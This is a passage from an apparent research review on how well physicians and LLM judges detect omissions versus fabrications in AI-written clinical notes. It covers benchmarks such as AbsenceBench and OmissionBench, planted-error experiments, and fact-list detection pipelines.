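The errors may also differ in seriousness. For *RadMatch* (2026), a method for evaluating radiology reports, researchers planted only errors they intended to be clinically significant. Four radiologists who didn't know which errors had been planted reviewed the reports and judged that 71% of the hallucinations they found were clinically insignificant, because an added finding is often harmless. If physicians in an editing study leave such additions in place, the catch rate for fabrications will fall even if the physicians noticed every one.

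### An experiment that would settle it

A decisive experiment would use the same fact for both types of error. For the penicillin allergy from the phone call, researchers could prepare three versions of the note:

- The sound version says "Allergic to penicillin (facial swelling)".
- The omission version says nothing about allergies.
- The fabrication version says "No known drug allergies".

Either flawed version could lead the next doctor to prescribe amoxicillin. Independent clinicians would rate the likely harm of each, and the researchers would keep only pairs with similar ratings. An entirely invented detail, such as the chest examination, has no corresponding fact to omit, so they would have to pair it with an omission of similar seriousness.

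Researchers would also need to agree in advance on which facts a note must contain. In a study by Lin and colleagues, two clinicians reviewed 250 possible omissions. At least one of them considered 141 meaningful, but both agreed on only 71. If the experiment included the other 70, it would count some differences of opinion as failures to notice. Using only facts that every clinician on a panel requires would avoid this, but the results would apply only to clear-cut omissions, which may be the easiest to catch.

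Each physician would see one version of each note, and different physicians would see different versions. If physicians catch 40% of fabrications and 30% of omissions, an experiment would need about 350 reviews of each error type to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Biro's study had 40 of each. Ninety physicians could provide 360 of each if each physician reviewed 40 notes, four with an omission, four with a fabrication and 32 with neither. In practice, the researchers would need somewhat more reviews, because reviews by the same physician or of the same note are not independent.

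The 32 sound notes keep errors fairly rare, as they would be in a usable product. They also show how often physicians delete or add details when a note has nothing wrong with it. A physician who shortens every note will delete some fabrications by accident, and one who adds details to every note will restore some omissions. The physicians should believe they are approving notes as usual, and learn about the planted errors afterwards.

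The researchers could repeat the experiment with three groups of physicians to find out why any gap exists. One group would have only the note, another would also have the recording and its transcript, and the last would have all of these plus a written list of required entries. Software would log which parts of the transcript each physician opened or searched, to distinguish those who looked for an error and missed it from those who never looked.

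If fabrications are easier to catch because reviewers can look them up, the gap should be small in the group with only the note, where physicians have nothing to check it against. The gap should grow when physicians have the recording, provided that they use it to check claims and don't listen to the whole call. Adding the list should then shrink the gap, because "allergies" would be written there as an item to check. If the gap stayed the same with the list, it could not be mainly because physicians have trouble thinking of the missing fact.

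Another group could conduct the consultations themselves, with actors as patients, and review the notes a few hours later. Researchers could also vary whether they remove every mention of a fact or only some, since Fox and colleagues found no published figure for how often people notice partial omissions.

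## Do AI reviewers miss omissions more often than fabrications?

In most experiments that test both, LLM judges miss omissions far more often than fabrications. The physicians in the planted-error study caught both at similar rates, but language models show a wide gap when they compare a poem with an edited copy, check an answer key, or check a clinical note against a transcript. Many of these models answered without reasoning first. Reasoning and switching models both help, but the gap remained in clinical notes.

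### Finding the missing lines of a poem

In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can find deleted text when given the original. They removed about a tenth of the lines from poems, lists of numbers and proposed changes to computer code, then gave a model both versions and asked it to list the missing lines. In one example, the original runs 117, 121, 125, 129 and the edited version runs 117, 125, 129. Every deleted line counts, so the task requires no judgement about importance, and a simple computer program could do it perfectly.

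The researchers scored each answer with F1, which combines precision and recall:

- F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A model can't get a good F1 by listing every line of the poem as missing. Its recall would be 100%, but only a tenth of the lines would really be missing, so its F1 would be 18%.

The best of the 14 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, averaged 71.2%. GPT-4o averaged 42.0%, and no model scored above 40% on the code. The models did worse when fewer lines were missing, which suggests that a single omission, such as a missing allergy, may be especially hard for them to detect.

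Three of the models were also tested on finding lines of Harry Potter text added to the poems and code. They found these insertions with an F1 of about 99.5% in poems and at least 86.2% in code. For deletions, their F1 was between 30.2% and 73.5% in poems and between 29.0% and 35.7% in code.

The choice of inserted text probably exaggerates this gap. A line about Harry Potter looks out of place in an old poem, so a model could find it without checking the original. A fairer test would insert lines from other poems in the same style, which a model could find only by comparing the two versions.

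### Nothing to attend to

Fu and colleagues suggest that LLMs miss omissions because of attention, the mechanism by which a model uses earlier text while it writes. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a "key" for each one. At each step it also computes a "query" for the information relevant to that step, compares it with all the keys, and draws most on the tokens that match best. An inserted line has keys that the query can match, but a deleted line leaves none in the edited version. The deleted line's tokens are still in the original, but nothing about them shows that they are missing from the edited version.

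To test this, the researchers put a marker reading "missing line" wherever they had deleted something. The table gives the average F1 across poems, numbers and code:

| Model | No marker | With marker |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.9% | 83.3% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 35.5% | 52.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40.2% | 62.1% |

A row of ten underlines also helped, though less. These results fit the attention explanation but don't rule out others, because a marker shows where the gap is and would help any reader, human or machine. The researchers did not examine the models' attention directly, and they call their explanation an initial hypothesis. Markers also can't help someone reviewing a real note because, as Fox and colleagues point out, a reviewer who could place one correctly would already have found the omission.

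The poem test does show that models' difficulty with omissions goes beyond working out what a text should contain. The models had the original poem, so they only had to check each of its lines against the shortened version. A patient person with both versions could find every deletion.

Some models seem to attempt this when they can reason before answering. They often write several times the document's length, which Fu and colleagues take as a sign that the models may be reconstructing the original. Reasoning helped only a little, raising Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average from 66.9% to 69.6% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 63.6% to 71.2%.

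All of these models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence of how newer models would do on the same test. Fu and colleagues also warn that even a model that found every deleted line could fail to notice missing evidence or a missing step in an argument.

### Planted errors in answer keys

In the answer-key study behind the proof described earlier, Chen and colleagues also added wrong words to some keys, removed correct words from others, and asked language models to review the keys. The models detected the additions six to seven times as often as the omissions.

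That ratio is too generous to the models' skill with additions, because they also reported wrong words in keys that had none. A reviewer who claimed to see a wrong word in every key would "catch" all the planted ones. The researchers therefore subtracted the false-alarm rate on sound keys from the detection rate on flawed ones:

| Planted error | Detection rate minus false-alarm rate | Confidence interval |
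|---|---|---|
| Wrong word added | +0.30 | 0.22 to 0.40 |
| Correct word removed | +0.09 | −0.01 to 0.20 |

By this measure, the models were about three times as good at finding additions as omissions. The interval for omissions includes zero, so the models may have been unable to tell incomplete keys from complete ones.

Other experiments in the study suggest why. For each item, a model received 15 words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter", and either judged the words one at a time or listed all those that fit. The largest model in the main comparison, Qwen2.5 with 72 billion parameters, had an F1 of 0.77 when judging and 0.48 when listing. With rules about numbers, such as "is even", it judged perfectly but scored 0.79 when listing. So the model could recognize every correct number and still leave some out when it had to write the whole set at once.

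When Chen and colleagues asked the same models to write the rule as code, they scored about 0.99, so they had not misunderstood it. But the prompt had already stated the rule and the models only had to translate it, whereas nobody can give a judge a one-line rule for what a note about a cough must contain.

Reasoning made a large difference where a short rule existed, cutting the gap between judging and listing from 0.259 to 0.008 for GPT-5.1. When models had to write tests for computer programs from a description in prose, reasoning reduced that gap from 0.274 to 0.096 for Claude Opus but brought no improvement for GPT-5.1. These figures measure how well models write a set of correct answers, and reasoning may help more or less when they review one.

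### How OmissionBench plants an omission

To test judges on clinical notes, Fox and colleagues needed pairs that differ by one known fact. They couldn't use clinicians' notes as they stood, since those had omissions of their own, so they built OmissionBench in four steps:

1. A model lists the facts that a complete note of a consultation should contain. It sees only the transcript and has to quote a passage in support of each fact.
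2. Three further model checks look for facts that the transcript doesn't support, for trivial or missing items, and for information from outside the transcript. A list with serious problems gets one revision and is dropped if they persist.
3. The researchers use the list to repair an existing note, which becomes the clean version.
4. They make a copy with one fact removed, added or altered, and a panel of models confirms the removals.

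They tested the listing step on consultations they had written themselves, so they knew the facts in advance. The model recovered 646 of 650 facts in the 27 lists that passed the checks.

The finished set has 500 pairs. In 298 of them the flawed note lacks a fact, and in the other 202 it contains an added or altered one. The main tests used 495 pairs, including 293 omissions, plus 112 clean notes. In 150 of the 293 omissions, the note kept no trace of the fact. In 86 it kept a fragment, and in 57 it still stated the fact in full elsewhere.

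A "clean" note is complete only relative to its fact list, and 17 of the 98 repaired notes still failed the strictest check. Some of the judges' flags that were counted as false alarms may therefore have been correct.

### Two ways to score a judge

Fox and colleagues measure each judge in two ways. Paired discrimination compares the judge's verdicts on the two notes in a pair:

- paired discrimination = share of pairs in which the flawed note scores lower + ½ × share of ties

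A judge that guesses, or gives every note the same score, gets a paired discrimination of 0.5. The best basic judge scored the note with the omission lower in 43% of pairs, the same in 41%, and higher in 16%. Counting each tie as half, its paired discrimination was about 0.43 + 0.205, or 0.63.

A hospital never has an error-free version of a note to compare it with, so the researchers also measure single-note detection, the share of flawed notes that the judge flags. They report it beside the false-alarm rate, the share of error-free notes that the judge wrongly flags. They call detection usable if it exceeds the false-alarm rate by more than chance would explain and the false-alarm rate is at most 10%.

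### Eight judges

The researchers built eight judges from one GPT-family model by combining two options for each of three choices. They asked the judge only whether the transcript supports the note, or also whether the note is complete. They had it answer yes or no, or give a score from 0 to 10. They ran it once, or ran it eight times and combined the answers. In the table, "added or altered" and "omitted" give paired discrimination, and the last two columns give single-note results for omissions.

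| Judge | Added or altered | Omitted | Omissions flagged | Clean notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support only, yes/no, once | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Support only, yes/no, eight times | 0.904 | 0.509 | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| Support only, score, once | 0.911 | 0.549 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Support only, score, eight times | 0.944 | 0.582 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Support and completeness, yes/no, once | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
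| Support and completeness, yes/no, eight times | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Support and completeness, score, once | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Support and completeness, score, eight times | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

Every judge scored much higher on added or altered content (0.79 to 0.94) than on omissions (0.50 to 0.63). The judges in the top four rows scored near 0.5 on omissions, which is unsurprising because their prompts didn't mention missing facts. The relevant omission scores are those of the four judges that had to check completeness, which ranged from 0.54 to 0.63.

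The single-note results are worse. The completeness judge that gave one score flagged 58.7% of notes with added or altered content but only 4.7% of notes with an omission, slightly less than the 5.7% of clean notes it flagged. The yes/no completeness judges flagged about 40% of notes with omissions, but also about a third of the clean ones.

Omissions were easier to find when the missing content appeared nowhere else in the text. The best judge's paired discrimination was 0.690 for these omissions, compared with 0.526 when the content was restated elsewhere. Since a restatement may be enough for some readers, 0.690 is the fairer measure of the judge's ability, though it is still well below the 0.939 for added or altered content.

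Planted fabrications might also be easier to spot than natural ones. The researchers checked this with 300 of the physician-labeled MEDEC texts. The best judge's paired discrimination fell from 0.939 to 0.827, which narrows the gap between fabrications and omissions but leaves most of it. They found no suitable outside collection for omissions, so nobody has checked the omission result against physicians' independent labels.

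### Remedies that mostly moved the threshold

A judge that scores notes needs a threshold below which it flags them. If a hospital raises the threshold, the judge catches more flawed notes but also flags more sound ones. A new prompt can have the same effect by making the judge give every note a lower score.

The MEDEC texts contain no omissions, yet the judge flagged more of them when Fox and colleagues added an instruction to check for completeness. It flagged 96.8% of the flawed texts, up from 87.8%, and 72.9% of the sound texts, up from 52.8%. Its ability to tell the two apart hardly changed.

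They tried five kinds of remedy on the omission pairs:

| Remedy | Change in paired discrimination | Effect on single notes |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about completeness too | +0.036 to +0.082 | More flags on flawed notes and generally on clean ones |
| Ask for a score in place of yes or no | +0.043 to +0.073 | Fewer flags on both |
| Ask eight times and combine the answers | +0.009 to +0.052 | At most 3.6 points more detection |
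| Tell a commercial judge to report omissions | +0.051 | Detection up from 13.1% to 25.6%, false alarms unchanged at 12.1% |
| Let software rewrite the prompt | +0.004 | Detection down from 17 to 11 of 131 notes, false alarms unchanged at 6.4% |

The wording test used a prompt from the researchers' own company that included the statement "omissions are NOT errors". Deleting that statement did not improve the judge's detection of omissions, and only an explicit instruction to report important omissions did. This is an exception to the pattern, because detection rose without extra false alarms. But the false-alarm rate was already above 10%, and a paired discrimination of 0.556 is still close to guessing.

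For the last remedy, they used GEPA, a program that tries a prompt on examples, reads an account of the mistakes, rewrites the prompt, and keeps the new version if it scores better. GEPA used 45 consultations to revise the prompts and another 20 to choose among versions. The researchers then tested the winning prompts on 47 consultations that the program had never used. One of them, for a judge that checks facts one by one, gained 5.2 points of paired discrimination on the 20 consultations but lost 2.3 on the 47. The apparent gain on the 20 came from 8 wins against 3 losses, which could easily be luck.

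The remedies mostly moved the threshold, but the first three together also raised paired discrimination from 0.500 to 0.634, so the judges became a little better at telling flawed notes from clean ones. None of the five remedies gave the judge a particular fact to look for. One of the optimizer's prompts took a different approach and told the judge to list the transcript's facts before checking the note, but the judge had no room to reason, so it couldn't do this properly.

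### How much depends on the model and its settings?

The researchers ran the eight judges without reasoning and with a short limit on their answers, to match the cost of everyday use. They later let judges reason at length on 151 pairs, using some of the same prompts. The plain completeness judge improved from 0.570 to 0.670 on omissions, but a more elaborate prompt with eight worked examples improved only from 0.635 to 0.649. Reasoning also improved the results on added and altered content, so it didn't close the gap, though only 20 of the 151 pairs tested such content.

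Changing the model mattered more for single notes. With one of Google's Gemini models, the completeness judge that gave one score flagged 19.9% of notes with omissions and 2.1% of clean ones. With the same prompt, the GPT-family model had flagged more clean notes than flawed ones. Gemini's service doesn't let users turn reasoning off completely, so part of the improvement may come from reasoning rather than the model itself.

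The Gemini judge did better still with a looser threshold. When it flagged every note scoring below a perfect 10, it caught 44.9% of notes with omissions at a false-alarm rate of 9.6%, just inside the limit Fox and colleagues set for usable detection. They chose this threshold after seeing the scores, and they caution that it works only because this judge gives clean notes exactly 10, which it may not do elsewhere. Even so, as they acknowledge, the finding that ordinary judges can't detect omissions in single notes applies only to one family of models at one setting.

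The gap in detection rates between the two kinds of error is more robust. At its original threshold, the Gemini judge flagged 90.9% of notes with added or altered content, more than four times its rate for notes with omissions.

The way the researchers built the pairs could have affected the comparison, because all 202 pairs with added or altered content came from an earlier version of the benchmark, while most omission pairs were new. When they used only the omission pairs built by the new method, the gap for the best judge grew slightly, from 0.305 to 0.329. Each pair contains a single planted error, but real notes can contain several. On notes from the three commercial scribes, the best of the eight judges flagged 26 of 87 notes with a verified omission and 17 of 174 in which the census had found no error. Many of the 87 notes also had other errors, so the judge may have flagged some of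 them for a fabrication.

The researchers also have a commercial interest. Their company, Composo, sells tools for evaluating AI output, and the paper recommends a method they designed. A finding that ordinary judges fail helps make the case for such a product. But the failing judges include one that the company uses, which had a paired discrimination of 0.518 on omissions. The researchers also published the pairs, the prompts and the judges' verdicts, so others can rerun the test with newer models.

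### Chatbot answers and a contrary result

DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* that LLM judges are also poor at recognizing incomplete medical advice. They tested three models on two sets of answers to patients' questions. One set of 540 answers came with clinicians' notes on what was missing. The other set of 1,281 came with clinicians' lists of what a good answer should contain, though GPT-4.1 decided which items each answer met.

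The researchers report AUC, the probability that a judge gives a random incomplete answer a worse score than a random complete one, where 0.5 is chance. The judges' AUCs ranged from 0.49 to 0.66, excluding one set of results that the researchers considered circular. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would still have to read 90% to 92% of all the answers, about as many as if they picked answers to read at random.

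Worked examples and finer scoring rubrics made the judges flag more answers, which DeLucia and colleagues also describe as a shift in threshold. On the larger set of answers, with the simplest rubric, adding examples and more detailed instructions raised the share of incomplete answers that Llama 3.3 flagged from 4% to 47%. Its AUC rose from 0.53 to 0.63, so it also became somewhat better at telling complete answers from incomplete ones. The same change lowered GPT-5 mini's AUC from 0.64 to 0.58.

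Even when a judge and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, they often disagreed about what was missing. They named the same omission in only 24.6% of cases and entirely different ones in 30.2%, according to a GPT-5 mini classifier. For an answer about lifting weights during pregnancy, the clinician wanted a warning about weights that could fall on the abdomen, while the judge wanted advice on when to stop exercising and on conditions such as preeclampsia. The judge's points are reasonable, so some of this disagreement may reflect different views of what an answer should include, rather than a failure to notice what was missing.

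The study supports the finding that judges are bad at detecting omissions, but it can't show that they are worse at detecting omissions than fabrications, because it didn't test fabrications. Fox and colleagues cite another 2026 study by Dahlberg and colleagues that allows a comparison. In three languages, its clinical judge reacted about half as strongly to deletions as to altered content.

They also cite one opposite result. In *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions*, the study of mental health chatbots mentioned earlier, F1 was higher for omissions than for hallucinations. Fox and colleagues attribute this to differences in the task and the metric, because F1 depends on how common an error is.

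Suppose a judge catches half of all errors of any kind and wrongly flags 10% of sound texts. The table shows its F1 on 1,000 texts when the error is common and when it is rare:

| | Error in 500 texts | Error in 50 texts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 250 | 25 |
| False alarms | 50 | 95 |
| Precision | 83% | 21% |
| Recall | 50% | 50% |
| F1 | 0.63 | 0.29 |

The judge is equally good in both cases, but its F1 is more than twice as high for the common error. So a higher F1 for omissions may just mean that the chatbots omitted things more often than they invented them. The task may also have made omissions easier to find, because some were unanswered parts of a question, and a judge can see from the question what the answer should have covered.

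## Can omissions be found by listing the facts first?

Listing the facts first helps to find omissions, but the better of two detectors built on this idea still missed nearly two thirds of the clinical notes with a planted omission. In this method, a model uses the source to make a *fact list*, a list of what the text should contain, independently of the text itself. The model then only has to check whether the text contains each fact, rather than answer the open question "is anything missing?"

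The idea is older than LLMs. In the Pyramid method, which Nenkova and Passonneau introduced in 2004, several people summarize the same documents, and an assessor lists the pieces of content in their summaries. A piece that four people included counts four times as much as a piece that one person included. A new summary scores well if it contains the pieces that count most.

*MED-OMIT* (Schumacher, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2023) does not use the human summaries. As Lin and colleagues describe it, a model extracts individual facts from a doctor-patient conversation, and an LLM judge identifies which ones are missing from the note. Each missing fact is weighted by how much it changes a simulated list of possible diagnoses. This weighting could undervalue the penicillin allergy in the invented phone call, since the allergy affects the woman's treatment but not her diagnosis.

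### The phone call, fact by fact

Fox and colleagues built a detector that makes the list and checks it in separate steps. On the phone call it would work roughly like this:

1. **List.** A model reads the call, but not the note, and lists the ten facts with a quotation for each.
2. **Audit.** A second model drops facts that a note needn't record, such as the wedding and the honey and lemon. It grades the other eight as critical, supporting or peripheral. Under the researchers' written rubric, a missing drug allergy is critical and a missing occupation is normally supporting.
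3. **Check.** Another model gets the note and the eight facts, without their grades, and marks each as fully present, partly present or absent. It marks the allergy absent.
4. **Second look.** A model searches the note for the allergy again. It can overrule the check only by quoting words that are really in the note.
5. **Decision.** The software flags the note because a critical fact is absent.

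The reviewer then learns that the penicillin allergy is missing and sees the passage where the woman mentioned it. But none of these steps would catch "Chest clear on examination", because no fact on the list corresponds to that claim.

Real consultations produce longer lists. In one test, the first step listed an average of 39.2 facts, and 37.6 remained after the audit. The second look reversed 79 of 299 "absent" verdicts but made no measurable difference to how well the pipeline distinguished flawed notes from sound ones.

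### A pipeline and a single prompt

The second detector is the optimizer-written prompt mentioned earlier, which tells a judge to list the transcript's facts before checking the note. It failed when the judge had no reasoning allowance. Fox and colleagues reran it with a large allowance and flagged every note that scored below a perfect 10. Unlike the pipeline, this judge sees the note while listing the facts, so the note could influence what it lists.

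The table compares both detectors with the best of the eight plain judges:

| | Best plain judge | Pipeline | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission flagged | 8.3% | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Sound notes flagged | 6.5% | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Paired discrimination, omissions | 0.634 | 0.795 | 0.670 |
| Paired discrimination, added or altered content | 0.939 | 0.661 | 0.978 |
| Cost per note | $0.036 | $0.45 | $0.046 per run |
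| What the reviewer gets | A score | The missing fact and its grade | A score |

The single prompt catches more omissions, but the pipeline raises fewer false alarms. The single prompt detected 58.9% of the omissions graded critical, compared with 39.7% for the pipeline. The pipeline does badly on added and altered content because a fabrication doesn't remove any fact from the note, so anyone using it needs a separate check for fabrications.

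Most of the pipeline's cost comes from the audit (71%) and the first list (19%). Notes on the same consultation can share a list, which reduced the cost to $0.14 per note in the researchers' test. One run of the single prompt costs about a tenth as much as the pipeline, but the prompt's 36.9% is a majority verdict from three runs, which together would cost about $0.14. Single runs caught 38.6% to 41.0% of the flawed notes and flagged 6.2% to 9.8% of the sound ones.

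Both detectors raised many more flags on notes from the three commercial scribes. The pipeline flagged 51.7% of the notes with a verified omission and 22.4% of those in which the census had found no error. The single prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2%. Some of these false alarms may be real omissions, since the census applied a strict standard. When the researchers reset the single prompt's threshold for these notes, it caught 32.2% at a false-alarm rate of 5.2%. The best plain judge had caught 29.9% at 9.8%, so the single prompt's advantage on real notes was mostly fewer false alarms. The researchers did not adjust the pipeline in the same way.

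### A physician's verdict on ten disagreements

A physician who was one of the study's authors reviewed ten notes on which the pipeline and the best plain judge disagreed. For each note, the physician only had to decide whether a particular fact was in it, without knowing which detector had reached which verdict or whether anyone had altered the note. All ten decisions matched the pipeline's.

The ten-out-of-ten result is less impressive than it sounds. In six of the notes, the pipeline had named the fact that Fox and colleagues had deleted, such as an allergy to the antibiotic clindamycin, so the correct answer was known beforehand. Two others contained a different planted error, which could have justified the plain judge's flag. The physician also judged facts the detectors had already named, so the exercise can't reveal facts the pipeline failed to list.

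In a second session, the physician graded ten of the missing facts that had caused the pipeline to flag a note, all of which the pipeline had labeled critical. The physician at first agreed that one was critical, and raised that to six after reading the pipeline's reasons, but considered all ten clinically important. A flag therefore usually points to a fact worth recording, even if "critical" overstates its importance.

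### How much of the gain comes from the list?

To separate the list from the checking, Fox and colleagues gave a plain judge the pipeline's fact list but still asked it for one score for the whole note. They compared it with the same judge without a list and with a shorter version of the pipeline, which has no audit and gives a separate verdict on each fact:

| | Paired discrimination on omissions |
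|---|---|
| Plain judge, no list | 0.570 |
| Plain judge with the list | 0.634 |
| Separate verdict on each fact | 0.786 |

The list accounts for 0.064 of the total gain of 0.216, or about a third, and the separate verdicts account for the rest. The split is approximate because the judge with the list ran only once, and the judge without it varied between 0.508 and 0.603 over three runs. Still, a judge that has the right list but gives only an overall score seems to leave much of the list's information unused. This judge gave only four different scores across 198 notes.

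The single prompt is weaker evidence that listing helps. On the same notes and with the same reasoning allowance, its paired discrimination was 0.669, compared with 0.670 for a plain judge with no instruction to list anything. The prompt's measured advantage is that it gives nearly every sound note exactly 10, which makes a simple threshold possible. The researchers didn't test whether the plain judge would also do this when given room to reason, though the plain Gemini judge described earlier did give sound notes exactly 10.

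Fox and colleagues argue that the pipeline and the prompt both use listing despite being developed independently, which suggests that listing is what works. The plain judges' results undercut this argument for the prompt but not for the pipeline. A Gemini model's paired discrimination was 0.798 when it checked the pipeline's facts one by one and 0.668 when it judged whole notes.

### Why a list of 62 facts flagged almost every note

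A list of facts is useful only if a sound note would include them. Fox and colleagues also tried a deliberately simple method, modeled on a widely used software library called RAGAS. It listed about 62 facts per consultation, without auditing them, and flagged any note that did not cover them all. It flagged 99.0% of the notes with an omission and 98.7% of the sound notes.

If somebody added the penicillin allergy to the note about the phone call, a method that requires all ten facts would still flag it, because it doesn't mention the wedding or the honey and lemon. The problem grows with the number of facts. If a sound note had a 93% chance of containing each of 62 facts, and these chances were independent, only about 1% of sound notes would contain them all.

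The simple method's verdicts did contain useful information. Its coverage score, roughly the share of listed facts in the note, had a paired discrimination of 0.817, higher than any plain judge's. When the researchers let a note miss some facts before flagging it, the method caught 20.9% of omissions at a false-alarm rate of 10.0%.

But one missing fact barely changes an average when a note has about 38 facts. In the pipeline's results, sound notes had an average coverage score of 0.953 and notes with an omission 0.929. Flagging a note when even one critical fact is absent works better. On one set of notes, this rule caught 20.6% of omissions at a false-alarm rate of 2.1%, while a threshold on the average caught 7.6% at the same rate. The researchers chose the rule after seeing the results, which could have made it look better than it is, but it did at least as well on the omissions that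 played no part in the choice, catching 27.8%.

The flagging rule depends on how the facts are graded. When Fox and colleagues also flagged notes for missing supporting facts, detection rose to 59.0%, but the pipeline also flagged 35.7% of the sound notes. Listing the facts first therefore still requires a criterion for which ones a note must include. The audit supplies one by grading facts as critical or supporting, and changing where it divides the two affects the results more than any of the prompt changes did.

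### When the fact is still somewhere in the note

Neither detector can find an omission when the note states the same fact somewhere else. If the invented note ended with "Prescribed doxycycline because of her penicillin allergy", the pipeline would find the allergy there and raise no flag. The pipeline caught none of the 57 planted omissions of this kind, and the single prompt caught four (7.0%), about the same as its false alarm rate on sound notes.

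The instructions partly require this. The shorter pipeline's fact-checking instructions count a fact as present even if it is "in an unexpected section of the note". The single prompt instructs the judge not to penalize a note for recording a fact only once. Whether such a mention is enough depends on the inclusion criterion.

In 55 of 61 such cases, the surviving mention was under a different heading from the deleted one, so a reader could easily overlook it. Fox and colleagues suggest checking coverage section by section. The list would then contain "the allergy section names penicillin" instead of "the patient is allergic to penicillin", and the note above would fail the check. They haven't tested this, and it would suit only notes whose sections have agreed contents.

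### Learning from past summaries

Lin and colleagues used clinicians' past decisions to determine what belongs on the list. Their system, OmitEHR, checks LLM-written summaries of hospital stays. They took 2.9 million sentences of notes from 5,000 admissions to a large academic medical center and compared each sentence with the summary a clinician had written at the time. GPT-5-mini labeled 5.9% of the sentences as directly included in the summary, 30.5% as indirectly reflected and 63.5% as absent.

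They then trained a much smaller model to predict which sentences from the whole record a clinician would include. For a new patient, an LLM has to check only the 100 highest-ranked sentences against the generated summary. Screening one summary took a little under 20 seconds and cost between 3 and 13 cents. Having an LLM judge the importance of every sentence cost about six times as much.

Two clinicians reviewed the ten highest-ranked candidate omissions from each method for 25 admissions, without knowing which method had produced them. At least one clinician confirmed an average of 5.6 of OmitEHR's ten, compared with 3.3 of the ten from the method that used an LLM throughout. The clinicians saw a short LLM-written explanation for each candidate, which may have made some seem more relevant. They judged only sentences that the methods had found, so the review gives no estimate of how many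 omissions the methods missed.

The labels can also miss omitted details. A sentence counts as indirectly reflected if it supports something in the summary but adds a value, time or method that the summary lacks. OmitEHR reports only sentences with no coverage at all, so if a summary mentions an antibiotic but leaves out the dose, the sentence with the dose could count as covered.

### Checking without asking a judge

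The other two routes don't ask a language model for its opinion of the summary. COVERAGE-TRACE, the method described earlier that alters one fact in the source, measures how much less probable the summary becomes:

- change = average log-probability per token with the original source − average log-probability per token with the altered source

Suppose a summary that mentions the fact has an average of −2.00 with the original source and −2.30 with the altered one, a change of 0.30. For a summary that omits the fact, the averages might be −2.10 and −2.12, a change of 0.02. The smaller change suggests an omission.

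Karkehabadi and colleagues tested whether the method responds to the chosen fact or to any change in the source. It scored 0.713 to 0.779 with one altered version of the right fact, and 0.533 to 0.553 when they shuffled which alteration went with which summary, where 0.5 is chance. Deleting the fact worked about as well as replacing it. The signal therefore comes from the chosen fact, but much of it depends on wording, since scores fell after the correction for rewording.

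COVERAGE-TRACE could replace the check in the pipeline but not the list, because somebody still has to choose each fact. Its best scores come from averaging over up to three alterations of each fact. It also needs a model that gives users the probability of each token.

EmbedKDECheck, by Oukelmoun and colleagues, checks a summary without listing the facts first. It represents every word of the source and the summary as a point in a space where words with related meanings lie close together. It then estimates how densely the summary's words fill each part of this space. A source word in a sparse area probably has no counterpart in the summary, and the most isolated word determines the summary's score. In one of their examples, a report describes a hepatectomy (the removal of part of the liver) without later infection, and the summary mentions only "surgery". The words "hepatectomy" and "infection"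 fall in sparse areas. The program needs no LLM and runs on an ordinary computer with 2.4 GB of memory.

For the test, GPT-4 produced 674 fictitious French medical reports and two summaries of each, one from the full report and one from the report after researchers had deleted about half its sentences at random. EmbedKDECheck reached an F1 of 0.91, with a precision of 0.93 and a recall of 0.88. The best competing method, which used GPT-4, reached 0.85. Because half the summaries were flawed, a program that flagged every summary would have had an F1 of 0.67.

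Deleting half a report is a much cruder change than leaving out an allergy. When Karkehabadi and colleagues tried their own English version of EmbedKDECheck on meeting summaries that lacked a single fact, it scored 0.501, no better than chance. Their version may have been worse than the original, but the method has a more basic limitation, because distance between words doesn't measure importance. The phone call mentions penicillin and a wedding. The note contains "doxycycline", which is close in meaning to "penicillin", but nothing close to "wedding", so the program could treat the wedding as the more serious omission.

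### What if the list is incomplete?

A fact list can also have omissions. If the model overlooks the penicillin allergy when it lists the facts of the call, no later step will check for it, and the pipeline will pass a note that leaves it out. A second list could check the first, but it could be incomplete too.

Lists learned from clinicians' writing have the same gaps as that writing, and Fox and colleagues found many gaps in the reference notes they checked. Habitual gaps matter more than occasional ones. If doctors mention a drug allergy in 90 of 100 summaries, OmitEHR can learn that allergies belong there and flag the ten summaries that don't mention one. But if doctors hardly ever write down that a patient lives alone, it will learn to rank that fact low, even if the nurse who arranges home care needs it.

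The best answer to the objection so far is the recovery test, in which a model listed the facts in consultations that Fox and colleagues had written themselves. The model recovered 646 of the 650 facts on the original lists (99.4%), and at least 93.8% in each consultation. It also found 13 important facts that were missing from the original lists.

If the pipeline's lists are nearly as complete, gaps in them can't explain why it missed three quarters of the omissions. Detection rose from 24.6% to 59.0% when supporting facts also counted, which suggests that the pipeline often listed the missing fact but didn't mark it as critical, and that deciding which facts matter was a bigger obstacle in this test than listing them.

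The recovery test has several limits, though. It leaves out three of the 30 consultations because the model's lists for them failed later checks, and the remaining lists averaged 42.4 required facts, compared with 24.1 in the originals. A longer list is more likely to include any given fact, but it also raises more false alarms unless something shortens it. The consultations were also tidier than real speech. On recordings of mock consultations between clinicians and actors, 19 of 57 lists initially failed the checks, partly because the model turned garbled audio into definite facts. Changes to the procedure reduced the failures to four.

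It's also unclear how far the original lists represent human judgement. The researchers say human authors wrote them, but in describing the published data they call all the fact lists model outputs. If models wrote both sets, the agreement between them is weaker evidence of what a clinician would have listed.

The test also can't detect a fact that both lists lack. Suppose a scribe leaves out 5% of the required facts and the list leaves out 1%. If these omissions are independent, only 0.05% of the facts are missing from both. But if the scribe and the list tend to omit the same facts, such as a remark that the recording barely picked up, as many as 1% could be missing from both.

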